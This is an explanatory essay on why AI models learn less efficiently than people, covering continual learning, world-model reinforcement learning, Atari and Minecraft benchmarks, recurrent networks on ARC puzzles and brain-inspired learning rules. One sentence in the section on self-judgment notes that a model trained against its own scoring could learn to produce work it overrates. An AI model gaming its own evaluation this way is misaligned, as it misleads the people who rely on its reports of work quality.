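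To test this, the researchers converted Meta's Llama 3 models and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had to learn Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in the context and translate them into English. When the models learned each language separately, Hope did at least as well as the ordinary version. When they learned one after the other, the ordinary version lost nearly all it had gained, while Hope with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as the ordinary version had done on each language separately. This reduced forgetting, but a year at work would involve learning far more than two things in sequence.

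Exact recall was again a weakness. When Behrouz and colleagues trained small models from scratch and hid a long identification code in 16,000 tokens, Hope without ordinary attention found the code 25% of the time, compared with 41% for a transformer. A version of Hope that kept attention scored 42%, so a model can have the extra levels of memory without losing the exact recall that attention provides.

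Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* by Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), describes the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. But the full paper says the problem is not solved in general, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some information to make room for more. Replay can fix forgetting caused by the order of training, as in the invoice example, but not forgetting caused by a lack of capacity.

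### Products in late 2026

Leading laboratories were still releasing models with fixed weights in October 2026, according to Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI*. The article describes a hypothetical law firm whose model trains on every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes. It suggests that laboratories may be holding back over safety, because a model that keeps changing can become very different from the one they tested before release. Forgetting and cost are also plausible reasons. Confidentiality is another difficulty, because removing a fact about a client from a model's weights is harder than deleting a note.

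Mint also describes a 2025 method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which a model writes its own training notes and updates its weights by training on them. With this method, a model with a billion parameters went from solving none of the puzzles in a test to more than 70%. A few companies say they already sell something similar. Radical Ventures, an investor in the AI company Writer, reports that Writer's models periodically add recent lessons to their weights, but an investor's account is weak evidence of how well this works.

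### A difference of degree

If Greenblatt is right that models fall short of people only in degree, judging their own work less reliably and learning less from each update, there is reason to expect steady progress. A model's judgment of its own work is hard to get right because it has to stay reliable while the model trains to score well by it. Otherwise the model will learn to produce work that it overrates. People learn more from each update partly because they are better at working out what caused a success or failure.

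When a commenter asked for evidence that RL was becoming more sample-efficient, Greenblatt admitted there was little public evidence of better RL algorithms. He inferred progress from the companies' strong incentives and from the long record of efficiency gains in pretraining, and he expected smarter models to learn more from each attempt.

Experience distillation is now more direct evidence for his view. It reached a much higher success rate than PPO with about a tenth of the attempts, and it starts from learning in context, which Greenblatt thought was a likely route to continual learning. But it does not improve a model's judgment of its own work, because an outside checker accepted or rejected every repair. In a job without such a checker, a manager might have to review about 53 attempts at one task.

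### Long memory and the first day at work

Nesov separates two things people call continual learning. One is a practically unlimited context that loses little quality as it grows, which he thought more likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. The other is coping with the first day in a job, which he thinks would take RL aimed at the obscure things one particular agent must handle. A model with perfect memory could recall every correction a bookkeeper had made and still be no better at spotting the next odd invoice. He therefore expected the first version of continual learning to add only modestly to AI companies' revenue.

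He also expects RL during training to become more general and to rely less on hand-made tasks. This would make models more evenly capable at standard work, but he doubts they would adapt to a specific job as well as people do.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 count against part of this argument. Models worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in very few moves, without RL on those games, so in-context learning can cover some of what a first day requires. Gou and colleagues' coding results fit Nesov's view better, since the model learned to repeat particular repairs but gained almost no extra advantage on new tasks in the same code.

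## Learned world models and planning

A salesperson can send a client only one proposal, but she can first imagine how the client would react to several versions. A program could do the same with a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the program's own actions. Model-based reinforcement learning (RL) plans or practices inside a world model to reduce the number of real interactions it needs. The RL that laboratories use on language models mostly works without a world model and learns only from attempts the language model actually makes.

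### Acting, predicting and practicing

Model-based RL repeats a loop:

1. The program acts in the real environment for a while.
2. It records what it saw, what it did, what happened next and any reward.
3. It trains the world model to predict the next situation and the reward from the current situation and the action.
4. It tries out actions inside the world model and trains itself towards the ones that turn out well.
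5. It acts in the real environment again, and the new recordings correct the world model's mistakes.

Programs differ mainly in the fourth step. The Dreamer programs imagine whole sequences of play and run RL on them. EfficientZero and its relatives instead search through several possible futures before they choose a move. They score an imagined path of H steps as

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V,

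where each r is a predicted reward, V is the predicted value of the situation at the end, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9. A path that earns one point at once and leads to a position worth 2 scores 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. A path that earns nothing for two steps and leads to a position worth 5 scores 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, so the program prefers it, without having tried either.

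Each real interaction can therefore support any number of imagined ones. These take computing power, and errors in the world model limit how far ahead the program can usefully predict. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all of 15 steps are right only 46% of the time. DreamerV3, a program from 2023, predicts 15 steps ahead, and *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this may be too many. Early in training, while its world model is still poor, the program described in that paper relies on the rewards it actually received.

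### Two hours of Atari

The usual test of sample efficiency for such programs is Atari 100k. A program starts from random weights and gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. Researchers convert its score to

(program's score − score of random play) / (person's score − score of random play),

so that 1 means human level. According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), the person had the same limit on practice.

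*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which did about as well as DQN had with 500 times as much play. EfficientZero V2 improved on it in 2024, with an average human-normalized score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29.

| Program | Plans or practices in a world model | Play per game | Average | Median | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
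| DQN, 2015 | No | 39 days | 2.20 | 0.96 | – |
| EfficientZero, 2021 | Yes | 2 hours | 1.90 | 1.16 | – |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | Yes | 2 hours | 1.12 | 0.47 | 9 of 26 |
| BBF, 2023 | No | 2 hours | 2.25 | 0.92 | 12 of 26 |
| EfficientZero V2, 2024 | Yes | 2 hours | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 of 26 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | No | 2 hours | 1.80 | 1.05 | 14 of 26 |

The averages overstate how well the programs play, because a few games with fast, frequent rewards produce very high scores. EfficientZero V2 got a normalized score of almost 14 in *Breakout*. It lost to the person in 11 games, including *Private Eye*, where it scored 100 points against 69,571, and *Seaquest*, where it scored 1,974 against 42,055.

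Knoche points out that in nine of those 11 games the person also beat every other program in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Some of the nine give rewards only after a long series of correct actions, and others require the player to explore a large maze. In *Freeway*, the player has to keep moving up through traffic and scores only on reaching the other side. EfficientZero V2 scored zero. A world model learns about rewards from its recordings, so if the program never gets across the road, the model can't learn that crossing earns points, whereas a person who sees a road tries to cross it. Chance also plays a part, since the first EfficientZero did get across.

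EfficientZero V2 may still hold the record. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* called it the state of the art in July 2025, and two strong programs from the second half of 2026 scored lower. One, from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is in the table. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes the other and reports only the average of the middle half of its scores, which is 0.96. EfficientZero V2's published scores give roughly 1.3 on the same measure.

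Neither the 2026 programs nor BBF, whose average score is close to EfficientZero V2's, plan or practice in a world model. They get more from two hours of play by training on the same recordings many times, with larger networks or ensembles. This also takes computing power: Feigenbaum and colleagues raised BBF's score from 0.84 to 0.96, but used about eight times as much computation. So the Atari results are good evidence that extra computation can replace real experience, but only modest evidence that the computation has to happen inside a world model.

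### Good players with poor world models

The world models inside these programs are also less accurate than you would expect from their scores. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five programs with world models on *Pong*, where scores run from −21 to 21. They then froze each world model and trained a new player entirely inside it.

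| Program | Original player in the real game | New player trained inside the frozen world model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In the imagined games, balls vanished or changed direction for no reason. Lu and colleagues repeated the test on all 26 Atari games with every program except DIAMOND, which took too much compute to run. The new players did worse in 22 to 26 of the games. Each original program was trained only once, but the differences are too large and consistent to be chance.

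A possible explanation is that the world model needs to be accurate only in situations close to the program's current way of playing, because the loop keeps supplying fresh recordings of those. A new player does things the old one had stopped doing, and the model predicts poorly in those situations. When Lu and colleagues froze the world models partway through training, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse but Simulus did not, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

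An employer could run into the same problem if it trained a world model on recordings of experienced staff. The recordings would contain few of the mistakes a new agent makes, so the model would be least reliable at predicting the consequences of those mistakes, which the agent most needs to learn. The agent would still have to do some real work under supervision to correct the model.

### Whether imagined practice counts as data

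EfficientZero V2's two hours of play do not include the steps it imagines. On simulated robot tasks, it examines 32 imagined situations each time it plans, while a rival program, TD-MPC2, examines 9,216. If it also examined 32 per action in an Atari game, 100,000 actions would involve 3.2 million imagined steps, equivalent to 64 hours of play. EfficientZero V2 also repeats its searches on old recordings, which adds more imagined steps.

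Byrnes would count this imagined practice when comparing AI with people, just as he counts AlphaZero's self-play. He would count it even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest. He argues that people's imagined practice replaces sensory data instead of adding to it, because someone playing chess in her head pays little attention to her surroundings.

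A commenter asked whether people might unconsciously run simulations orders of magnitude faster than real life. If they did, the brain's total experience, real and simulated, would also be much larger than the hours a person has lived. Byrnes finds this implausible but didn't give his reasons in that exchange.

Byrnes accepts that imagined practice is useful where data is scarce. An employer can reasonably count only real interactions, since a mistake in imagined practice uses a little electricity but can't lose a client. Byrnes's count is better for judging whether AI learns as the brain does, and by that count model-based RL closes much less of the gap.

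### Minecraft from recordings

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a program trained to find diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without any practice in the game itself. The task takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid players, which is more than a year of full-time work. The recordings included the players' actions and notes of events such as crafting a tool.

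Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video from the actions. It then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally practiced with RL inside its own world model. In 1,000 one-hour test games, it found diamonds 0.7% of the time. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine them, in 29% of the games, while a version of Google's Gemma 3 model that only imitated the players made one in 11%. So practice inside the world model helped, but the program still almost never found diamonds, even though people had supplied the list of intermediate goals.

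DreamerV3 had already found diamonds by playing the real game, without human examples. All of its runs succeeded within 100 million steps, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). If a step is one tick of the game's clock, which runs at 20 ticks a second, that is about 1,400 hours. By that estimate, Dreamer 4 needed at least as much experience as DreamerV3. Its advance was that it could learn entirely from others' experience, which matters for jobs where a half-trained agent could do damage.

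The result on labeled actions is more encouraging for sample efficiency. Videos are plentiful, but few come with a record of which keys the player pressed. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the video but hid most of the actions. With 100 hours of actions, the model got 85% of the benefit of having them all by one measure of image accuracy, and 100% by another. With 10 hours, it got 53% and 75%. It could also predict the effects of actions in two parts of the game, the Nether and the End, for which it had seen video but no actions.

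By analogy, a firm with thousands of hours of screen recordings might need keystroke logs for only a small share of them. But the measurements cover only the accuracy of the predicted video, and Hafner and colleagues didn't report whether an agent trained in the 100-hour version would find diamonds. The world model's memory also covered only 9.6 seconds. When people played inside it, they completed 14 of 16 short tasks, such as placing a torch, but objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed into others. An AI would have trouble learning bookkeeping in a simulated office where invoices changed in the same way.

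### Built-in ideas about objects and goals

Dubey and colleagues showed how much more slowly people learn a game when their prior knowledge is useless. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave some of that knowledge to a program called EMPA. It assumes from the start that a game consists of objects of different kinds, that some of them move or pursue goals, and that things happen when objects touch.

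EMPA describes each possible set of rules as a short program and uses Bayes' theorem to find the description that best explains its observations. With only ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. To narrow them down, EMPA deliberately causes contact between objects it has never seen touch. It then uses the most probable description as its world model and searches for a way to win.

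Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. They measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken).

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the games, and it beat them on about two-thirds. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while Double DQN took 250,000 steps to finish two.

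One of Knoche's readers objected that this result is not evidence about deep learning, because EMPA's knowledge does not come from training a neural network. The researchers wrote its ideas about objects and goals by hand. They also gave it a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so it never had to recognize anything in an image. And it described rules in a subset of the language used to write the games, which made the correct rules much easier to find than they would be in an office.

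EMPA is still strong evidence that a good prior can account for most of a thousandfold difference in learning speed. In 2021, it was unclear whether a network could learn such a prior. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it can, at least for small games, since nobody gave Astra a hand-written theory of objects.

### LeCun's alternative to predicting pixels

A world model that predicts images can mostly learn details that don't matter. If the ball in *Pong* covers 4 of an image's 4,096 pixels, a model that predicts everything except the ball gets 99.9% of the pixels right, but a player trained inside it can't win. When Lu and colleagues gave extra weight to errors around the ball, new players trained inside four of the five world models improved by 6 to 12 points, though they all remained far from the maximum score.

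LeCun has argued since 2022 for a design that doesn't predict pixels at all, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns the current scene x into a list of numbers, its embedding, and does the same for the next scene y. A predictor then has to work out the second embedding from the first and the action a. Training reduces

‖Predictor(Encoder(x), a) − Encoder(y)‖².

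The encoder can leave out unpredictable details. In a video from a moving car, for example, it can omit the fluttering of each leaf while keeping the paths of other cars, which are fairly predictable. A model that predicts pixels by minimizing squared error must also predict the leaves, and its best prediction is the average of the possible outcomes. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the best prediction is gray (0.5), so the picture blurs.

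If the encoder gives every scene the same embedding, the formula's error is zero even though the model has learned nothing. Designers prevent this by penalizing embeddings that vary too little or by computing the target with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

The best-known result comes from V-JEPA 2, which Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta released in June 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The robot planned by searching for actions whose predicted embedding was close to that of a picture of the goal. In laboratories it had never seen, it picked up objects and put them elsewhere in 65 to 80% of attempts. As with Dreamer 4, training on a large amount of passive video allowed the model to learn from a small amount of action data. More recently, *JEDI* (2026) applied joint embeddings to Atari 100k by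 adapting DIAMOND to generate embeddings instead of images.

Designs other than LeCun's also avoid predicting pixels. MuZero, which EfficientZero is based on, learns to predict rewards, values and good moves without having to reproduce the screen, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. EfficientZero V2 also trains its predicted next state to resemble the encoded real one, which is very close to LeCun's formula. By contrast, DreamerV3 learns mainly by reconstructing what it sees, and its designers found that it depended on this more than on the rewards. The results so far don't show that either approach is generally better.

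For office work, leaving out unpredictable detail could be a disadvantage. A bookkeeper needs every digit of a new account number, even though the digits can't be predicted. The blurring problem is also much smaller in text, because a language model gives each possible word a probability and doesn't have to output an average of them.

### A world model of office work

An agent in an office would have to predict how software and people respond to its actions, and what the consequences are weeks later. Software is the easiest to predict, because the agent can usually run a copy of it. One of Knoche's commenters observed that for tasks such as running commands and editing files, the practice environment is already a perfect model, and often takes less compute to run than a neural network that imitates it. Laboratories have therefore had a good reason not to pursue learned world models for programming.

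People are much harder to simulate. A useful world model would predict that a particular client will ask about delivery dates, or that the finance director will reject a report without a summary. Developers already use language models to play users in narrow settings. Knoche's examples include AMIE, a medical system from Google that practiced on simulated consultations, and Kimi K2, which Moonshot trained partly with simulated users. Such simulations can teach an agent how clients generally behave. The model would need a particular client's past emails to predict what that client will do, and there may be only a few dozen.

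Knoche thinks language models acquire an implicit world model in pretraining, since predicting text about events requires some knowledge of what leads to what. But he sees two obstacles to using it the way Dreamer uses its world model. Developers can't cleanly query it for imagined experience during training, and later training mixes its knowledge of the world with the model's habits and personality. A model that reasons in words before acting may partly get around these obstacles by predicting what would happen.

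Language helps with such planning because one step can cover many actions. At one action per second, a 40-hour week contains 144,000 actions, far too many to imagine one at a time. A plan in words can treat "get the client's approval" as a single step, so a week's project might take a dozen steps. With fewer steps, errors have fewer chances to build up, as long as the model correctly predicts how each step is likely to end.

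Nobody has yet shown that a language model's predictions about a workplace are accurate enough to train on. A direct test would be to have the model and a colleague who knows the client each predict the client's replies before they arrive, then compare their accuracy. Self-driving cars are a reason for some caution, because Knoche says that Waymo and Tesla already train their systems inside learned world models and have still used far more driving data than any person needs to learn to drive. He attributes this to the small computers in the cars, a limit that would not apply to an office agent running in a data center.

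## Whether a new architecture is needed

Developers can add memory, world models and longer practice to a transformer, but no combination they have tried learns a job the way a new employee does. Researchers disagree about whether combining these additions better and using more computing power would be enough, or whether something important has yet to be invented.

### What each side would change

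Byrnes takes the most radical position, that the brain runs a learning algorithm nobody has discovered, probably a form of model-based RL. Brains keep learning for life, and their cortical circuits look nothing like transformer layers. Pretraining also directly adjusts a model to output what people wrote, which he calls true imitative learning. Brains don't learn this way, because a person who copies someone has to choose to do it. Adopting the brain's algorithm would therefore change the layout, objective, learning rule and memory together.

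Byrnes also guesses that human-level AI could learn from scratch on a single gaming graphics card. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, such a card would do about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year, while Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. To learn within a year, the algorithm would therefore need thousands of times less computation than GPT-4 did, as well as less data. One of Knoche's commenters doubted this because training might take such a card years or decades. Byrnes says he bases his guess mainly on how much computing the brain does, so explaining away the gap in data would not refute it.

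Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the nonprofit Convergent Research, proposed a smaller change on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He suggests that the genome encodes a rich set of reward functions, which direct what a person learns. An infant born with an interest in faces, for example, will look at faces and so collect useful data about people. These functions would fit easily into the genome, unlike a trained network's weights. Applying this idea to AI would mean changing the training objective, but developers could keep the transformer.

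Curiosity is the best-tested of these drives, and the evidence on it is mixed. Agent57, an Atari program that rewarded itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, learned games it could not have learned without curiosity and beat the human benchmark in every game. But its slowest game took nearly 80 billion frames, or about 40 years of play. In 2022 DeepMind cut that about 200-fold, mainly by making the training faster and more stable rather than through curiosity. Byrnes, who has written a lot about reward functions, also doubts that they explain much of the gap. Knoche adds that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to tune the human drives, and that developers would need some extra computing power to recreate the more intricate ones.

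Gu thinks that models need to form higher-level abstractions and filter out noise. He says most of the work on a leading model now goes into preparing its data, and he suspects this is necessary because the models learn inefficiently. People also still design the tokens by hand, and he sees room for architectures that can handle rawer data. He leaves open whether the improvement would come from the layout, the objective or the learning algorithm.

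Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, doesn't propose a design but lists six unsolved problems in basic research: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Bouchard argues that scaling can't solve them and that language models have made no progress on any of them. The claim of no progress is now hard to defend. Bouchard's example of poor generalization is MuZero, which learned 57 Atari games but could not have played a 58th. GPT-6 Astra, however, finished nearly every level of 55 games that nobody had explained to it. Bouchard's case is stronger for continual learning and reliability, where the known methods still have serious gaps.

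Knoche thinks existing techniques are enough, and names world models, reward models, replay, synthetic data and continual learning. He expects the hard part to be scaling them up and making them work together in open-ended settings. This approach would greatly change the training objective and the memory, but might leave the network's layout and gradient descent mostly unchanged.

### What the brain proves

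Gu and Byrnes both argue from the brain. People learn language from perhaps a few hundred million words, so a learner doesn't inherently need trillions. But a brain differs from a transformer in its size, senses, body, evolved drives, learning rule and architecture, and any one or more of these could explain its efficiency. Testing whether architecture matters requires changing it while keeping everything else the same.

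In image recognition, a change of layout clearly reduced the training data needed. Suppose a network has to find edges in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. A fully connected layer with one output per pixel has 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about a million, and what it learns about an edge in one corner doesn't help it in another. A convolutional layer slides one small filter over the whole picture. A 3-by-3 filter has nine weights, and once it has learned to detect an edge in one place, it can detect the same edge everywhere. The layout builds in the assumption that an edge looks the same wherever it appears, so the network doesn't have to learn this from examples.

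The assumption built into convolutional networks gives them less of an advantage as data becomes plentiful. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied a nearly standard transformer to images. It has much less of this assumption built in, and it did slightly worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million pictures but better after 300 million.

An architecture can therefore act as a prior, which helps if it fits the task. For images, one such prior is that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. Nobody has identified a comparable assumption for office work, and it is hard to think of one so simple that holds for every firm's invoices, clients and software.

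### Recurrent networks on ARC puzzles

The most direct recent evidence on architecture comes from small networks trained from scratch on the ARC grid puzzles. In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient published one such network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). With 27 million parameters, it scored 41% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They attributed the score to its brain-inspired architecture, in which a slow planning module works with a fast module that handles details.

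Each module is a small transformer. If x is the encoded puzzle, and z_L and z_H are the lists of numbers that the fast module L and the slow module H keep updating, the network repeats

z_L ← L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← H(z_L + z_H).

The L module runs twice for every run of the H module, and one pass through the network contains two such rounds, or six module runs. The network feeds its result back in for another pass, up to 16 passes in total. Each module has four layers, so a puzzle can go through 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers, though the network stores weights for only eight. During training, the network gets a correction after every pass, so it learns to improve a draft answer.

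HRM also learns each puzzle differently from a language model, which receives the example grids in its context. HRM receives only the test grid and an identification number for the puzzle. It has to learn what the number means by training on that puzzle's examples, in up to 1,000 recolored, rotated or flipped versions. It never trains on the test answers.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which is impressive for such a small network. ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's score and used less computation.

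The repeated passes mattered far more. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. A network trained with many passes did over 15 points better even when it could make only one pass on the test, so most of the benefit came from training. ARC Prize also trained HRM on the examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, without the other 560 puzzles in its training set. It still scored 31%, so it was mostly learning each puzzle's rule from that puzzle's examples rather than a general skill at puzzles.

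*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM.

After training on 1,000 puzzles, each in 1,000 shuffled versions, TRM solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus and HRM solved 55.0%. Restoring two separate networks reduced TRM's score to 82.4%. Restoring HRM's training shortcut, which traces each error through only the last step or two of the computation, reduced it to 56.5%. The training shortcut therefore lowered the score about six times as much as the second network did.

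Some layout changes had large effects, but whether they helped depended on the task. Replacing attention with a simpler layer raised TRM's Sudoku score from 74.7% to 87.4%. The same change lowered its score on ARC-AGI-1 from 44.6% to 29.6%, and on large mazes from 85.3% to zero.

TRM's small size is also a little misleading. Its network has 7 million weights, but it also learns 512 numbers for each version of each puzzle. With 960 puzzles in 1,000 versions each, that adds about 490 million learned numbers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that replacing a puzzle's identification number with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero. TRM also chooses its answer by voting across 1,000 altered copies of each test puzzle, which added almost 11 points. Because it relies on so many variations and on familiar identification numbers, TRM does not seem to be a quick learner by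 the standards expected of an employee.

The best controlled study of these models, *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, September 2026), compared one shared module with two separate ones at the same total size. Neither was consistently better across the tasks. The study also trained the same network on the same data to restore missing operators in arithmetic expressions, using eight methods of tracing errors back through the repeated steps. Two of these methods traced errors through the same number of steps but at different places. On answers larger than any in training, the network got 71% right when trained with one of the two methods and 18% with the other.

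Recurrence, which is part of the architecture, helped greatly on some tasks. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' best recurrent model solved 98% of Sudokus and 85% of mazes, while their non-recurrent control solved 18% and 8%. These problems need many steps in a fixed order, and a network that reuses its layers can perform more steps. A language model can get a similar benefit by writing out its reasoning, because each new token gives it another pass through the same weights. That may be one reason transformers improved so much at such problems without a new architecture.

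### Ordinary transformers catch up

On ARC-AGI-1, the non-recurrent control scored 33.5%, compared with 59.5% for the best recurrent model. The results others have achieved without recurrence make this gap weaker evidence for it.

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an ordinary eight-layer transformer that almost exactly matched TRM after an hour and a half of training on one gaming graphics card. TRM had needed about three days on four much more expensive processors. The transformer's developer had expected to need new ideas to get that far. The score fell to 24% when the network was told only where each cell comes in a single line of symbols, rather than where it lies in the grid. It fell equally far without a learned label for each puzzle.

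Other plain networks have scored higher. *arc tiny transformer models* reports 47.75% for a transformer with 50 million parameters, after extra training on the test puzzles' examples. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) treats each grid as a picture and reports 60.4% for a standard vision transformer trained from scratch on ARC data alone, then on each new puzzle's examples.

| System | Network | ARC-AGI-1 score |
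|---|---|---|
| HRM | Two recurrent modules | 40.3% |
| TRM | One recurrent module | 44.6% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model | One recurrent module, with steadier updates | 59.5% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' control | Non-recurrent transformer | 33.5% |
| *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* | Ordinary transformer | 44% |
| *arc tiny transformer models* | Ordinary transformer | 47.75% |
| *ARC Is a Vision Problem* | Standard vision transformer | 60.4% |

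The training recipes differ, so the order of the top two means little. But the control clearly scored far below what a non-recurrent transformer can achieve, and much of the apparent 26-point benefit of recurrence probably came from that weak control.

In a stricter test of sample efficiency, the network learns from only one puzzle. Gu and Isaac Liao built CompressARC, which starts with random weights for each puzzle and looks for a compact description of its few examples. ARC Prize reports a score of about 20 to 34% on ARC-AGI-1, with no pretraining or outside data. This is remarkable because nearly all deep learning systems would memorize so few examples. It is also good evidence for Gu's belief in abstraction, since searching for a compact description is a change of objective. But the 67-cent transformer also got about 20% when it trained on each puzzle separately, though it used altered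 copies of the examples.

On puzzles of this kind, no architecture has shown a clear and lasting advantage over a well-trained transformer. The experiments barely test Byrnes's theory, because HRM and TRM are built from transformer layers and learn by backpropagation. They do weaken the common inference that if a brain-inspired design learns from little data, its resemblance to the brain must be the reason. The networks trained from scratch also still score well below pretrained language models such as Claude Opus 5, which scored 97.5%. Pretraining has so far helped more than any choice of architecture, although developers may have trained the language models on many similar puzzles.

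### Likeness to the brain

Other researchers compare networks with the brain directly. In 2025 Mick Bonner and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University built untrained image networks with several architectures and compared their responses to pictures with activity in the visual cortex of people and monkeys. Convolutional networks responded more like the brain as they got larger, while transformers and fully connected networks changed much less.

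This suggests that evolution may have given the visual cortex a useful starting layout. But a network's activity can resemble the brain's even if the network can't recognize objects. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained convolutional network matched activity in the first stage of the human visual cortex better than a trained one did. The untrained network recognized 10% of test images, no better than guessing among ten kinds of object, while the trained network recognized 75%. Even the better match was weak, with a correlation of 0.053. In a later visual area that helps to recognize objects, the study found no clear difference in match between networks that recognized objects well and those that didn't.

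Neither study measured how many examples a network needs. A convolutional layout may well save data on images, as it did in 2020, but resemblance to the cortex doesn't show how much data it saves.

### Backpropagation and optimizers

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to an error. Backpropagation calculates this by sending the error backward through the network, layer by layer, and multiplying it at each step by the same weights that carried the signal forward. The brain almost certainly doesn't do this. Its neurons have no obvious way to send precise errors back along the connections that brought the signal, or to wait while every layer updates in turn.

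Researchers have proposed several learning rules that a brain could follow. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next and adjusts to reduce its errors. Equilibrium propagation lets the network settle, nudges its output toward the right answer, and adjusts each connection according to how the activity at its two ends changes. Target propagation gives each layer its own target. These rules need only local information, but most of them run the network many times for each update or require additional networks. Knoche concludes that none matches backpropagation on the work that leading laboratories do, and he sees no reason why a rule that evolved for slow, noisy cells should work better on a graphics card.

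This reply is fairly convincing about speed but less so about data. In 2024, Yuhang Song and colleagues at Oxford studied networks that first adjust their activity to what it should have been, then change their weights. In small experiments, these networks learned from fewer examples than networks trained with backpropagation and retained more of their earlier learning. An employer would want both advantages, but nobody has shown them together in a large language model.

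Better optimizers are a more modest option. Once backpropagation has found the gradient, the optimizer determines how far to move each weight. Most laboratories have used an optimizer called Adam for a decade. Muon, introduced in 2024, adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that a few strong directions don't dominate the rest. In 2025 Jingyuan Liu and colleagues at Moonshot reported that Muon reached the same loss as the usual version of Adam with about 52% of the computation. When a model of a given size sees its text only once, half the computation also means half the text. Later that year, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned the competing optimizers equally carefully and found that the advantage was about 1.4 times for small models and fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Unlike most ways to save data, a better optimizer adds almost no computation, but the gain is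 tiny compared with a gap of thousands of times.

### Known parts and more computation

Knoche argues for continuity by pointing to the many techniques that already reduce the need for data. Nearly all of them, including ensembles, experience distillation and Dreamer's imagined practice, require more computing power in exchange. His example of a method that saves both data and computing power is pre-pretraining on artificial patterns, but its advantage disappeared when Stern and colleagues re-examined it.

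For common tasks this is a good trade, because developers can spread the cost over many sessions. It is less attractive for one client's month-end procedure, on which the employer in the earlier example could spend only $1,800. A method that learned the procedure from ten examples but needed $10,000 of computing would be no use there. Byrnes's hypothetical algorithm would be valuable to such an employer because it would need both fewer examples and less computing.

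The other weakness is that nobody has yet combined the parts, and no single part has closed the gap in open-ended work. Together they might close it, but each may also fail for reasons that appear only when they are combined.

One of Knoche's commenters thought that sample efficiency was solved only in the sense that the transformer had been solved two decades before anyone published it. The comparison is apt because the 2017 transformer relied on earlier methods. It used attention, which translation programs had used since 2014, along with shortcut connections between layers from 2015 and a method of stabilizing activity from 2016. It could be called a combination of known parts, but it was still a new architecture that changed the field. If a system that combines a world model, a lasting memory and a transformer learns a job in a month, people who think a new architecture is needed and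 people who think existing methods are enough will both be able to claim they were right.

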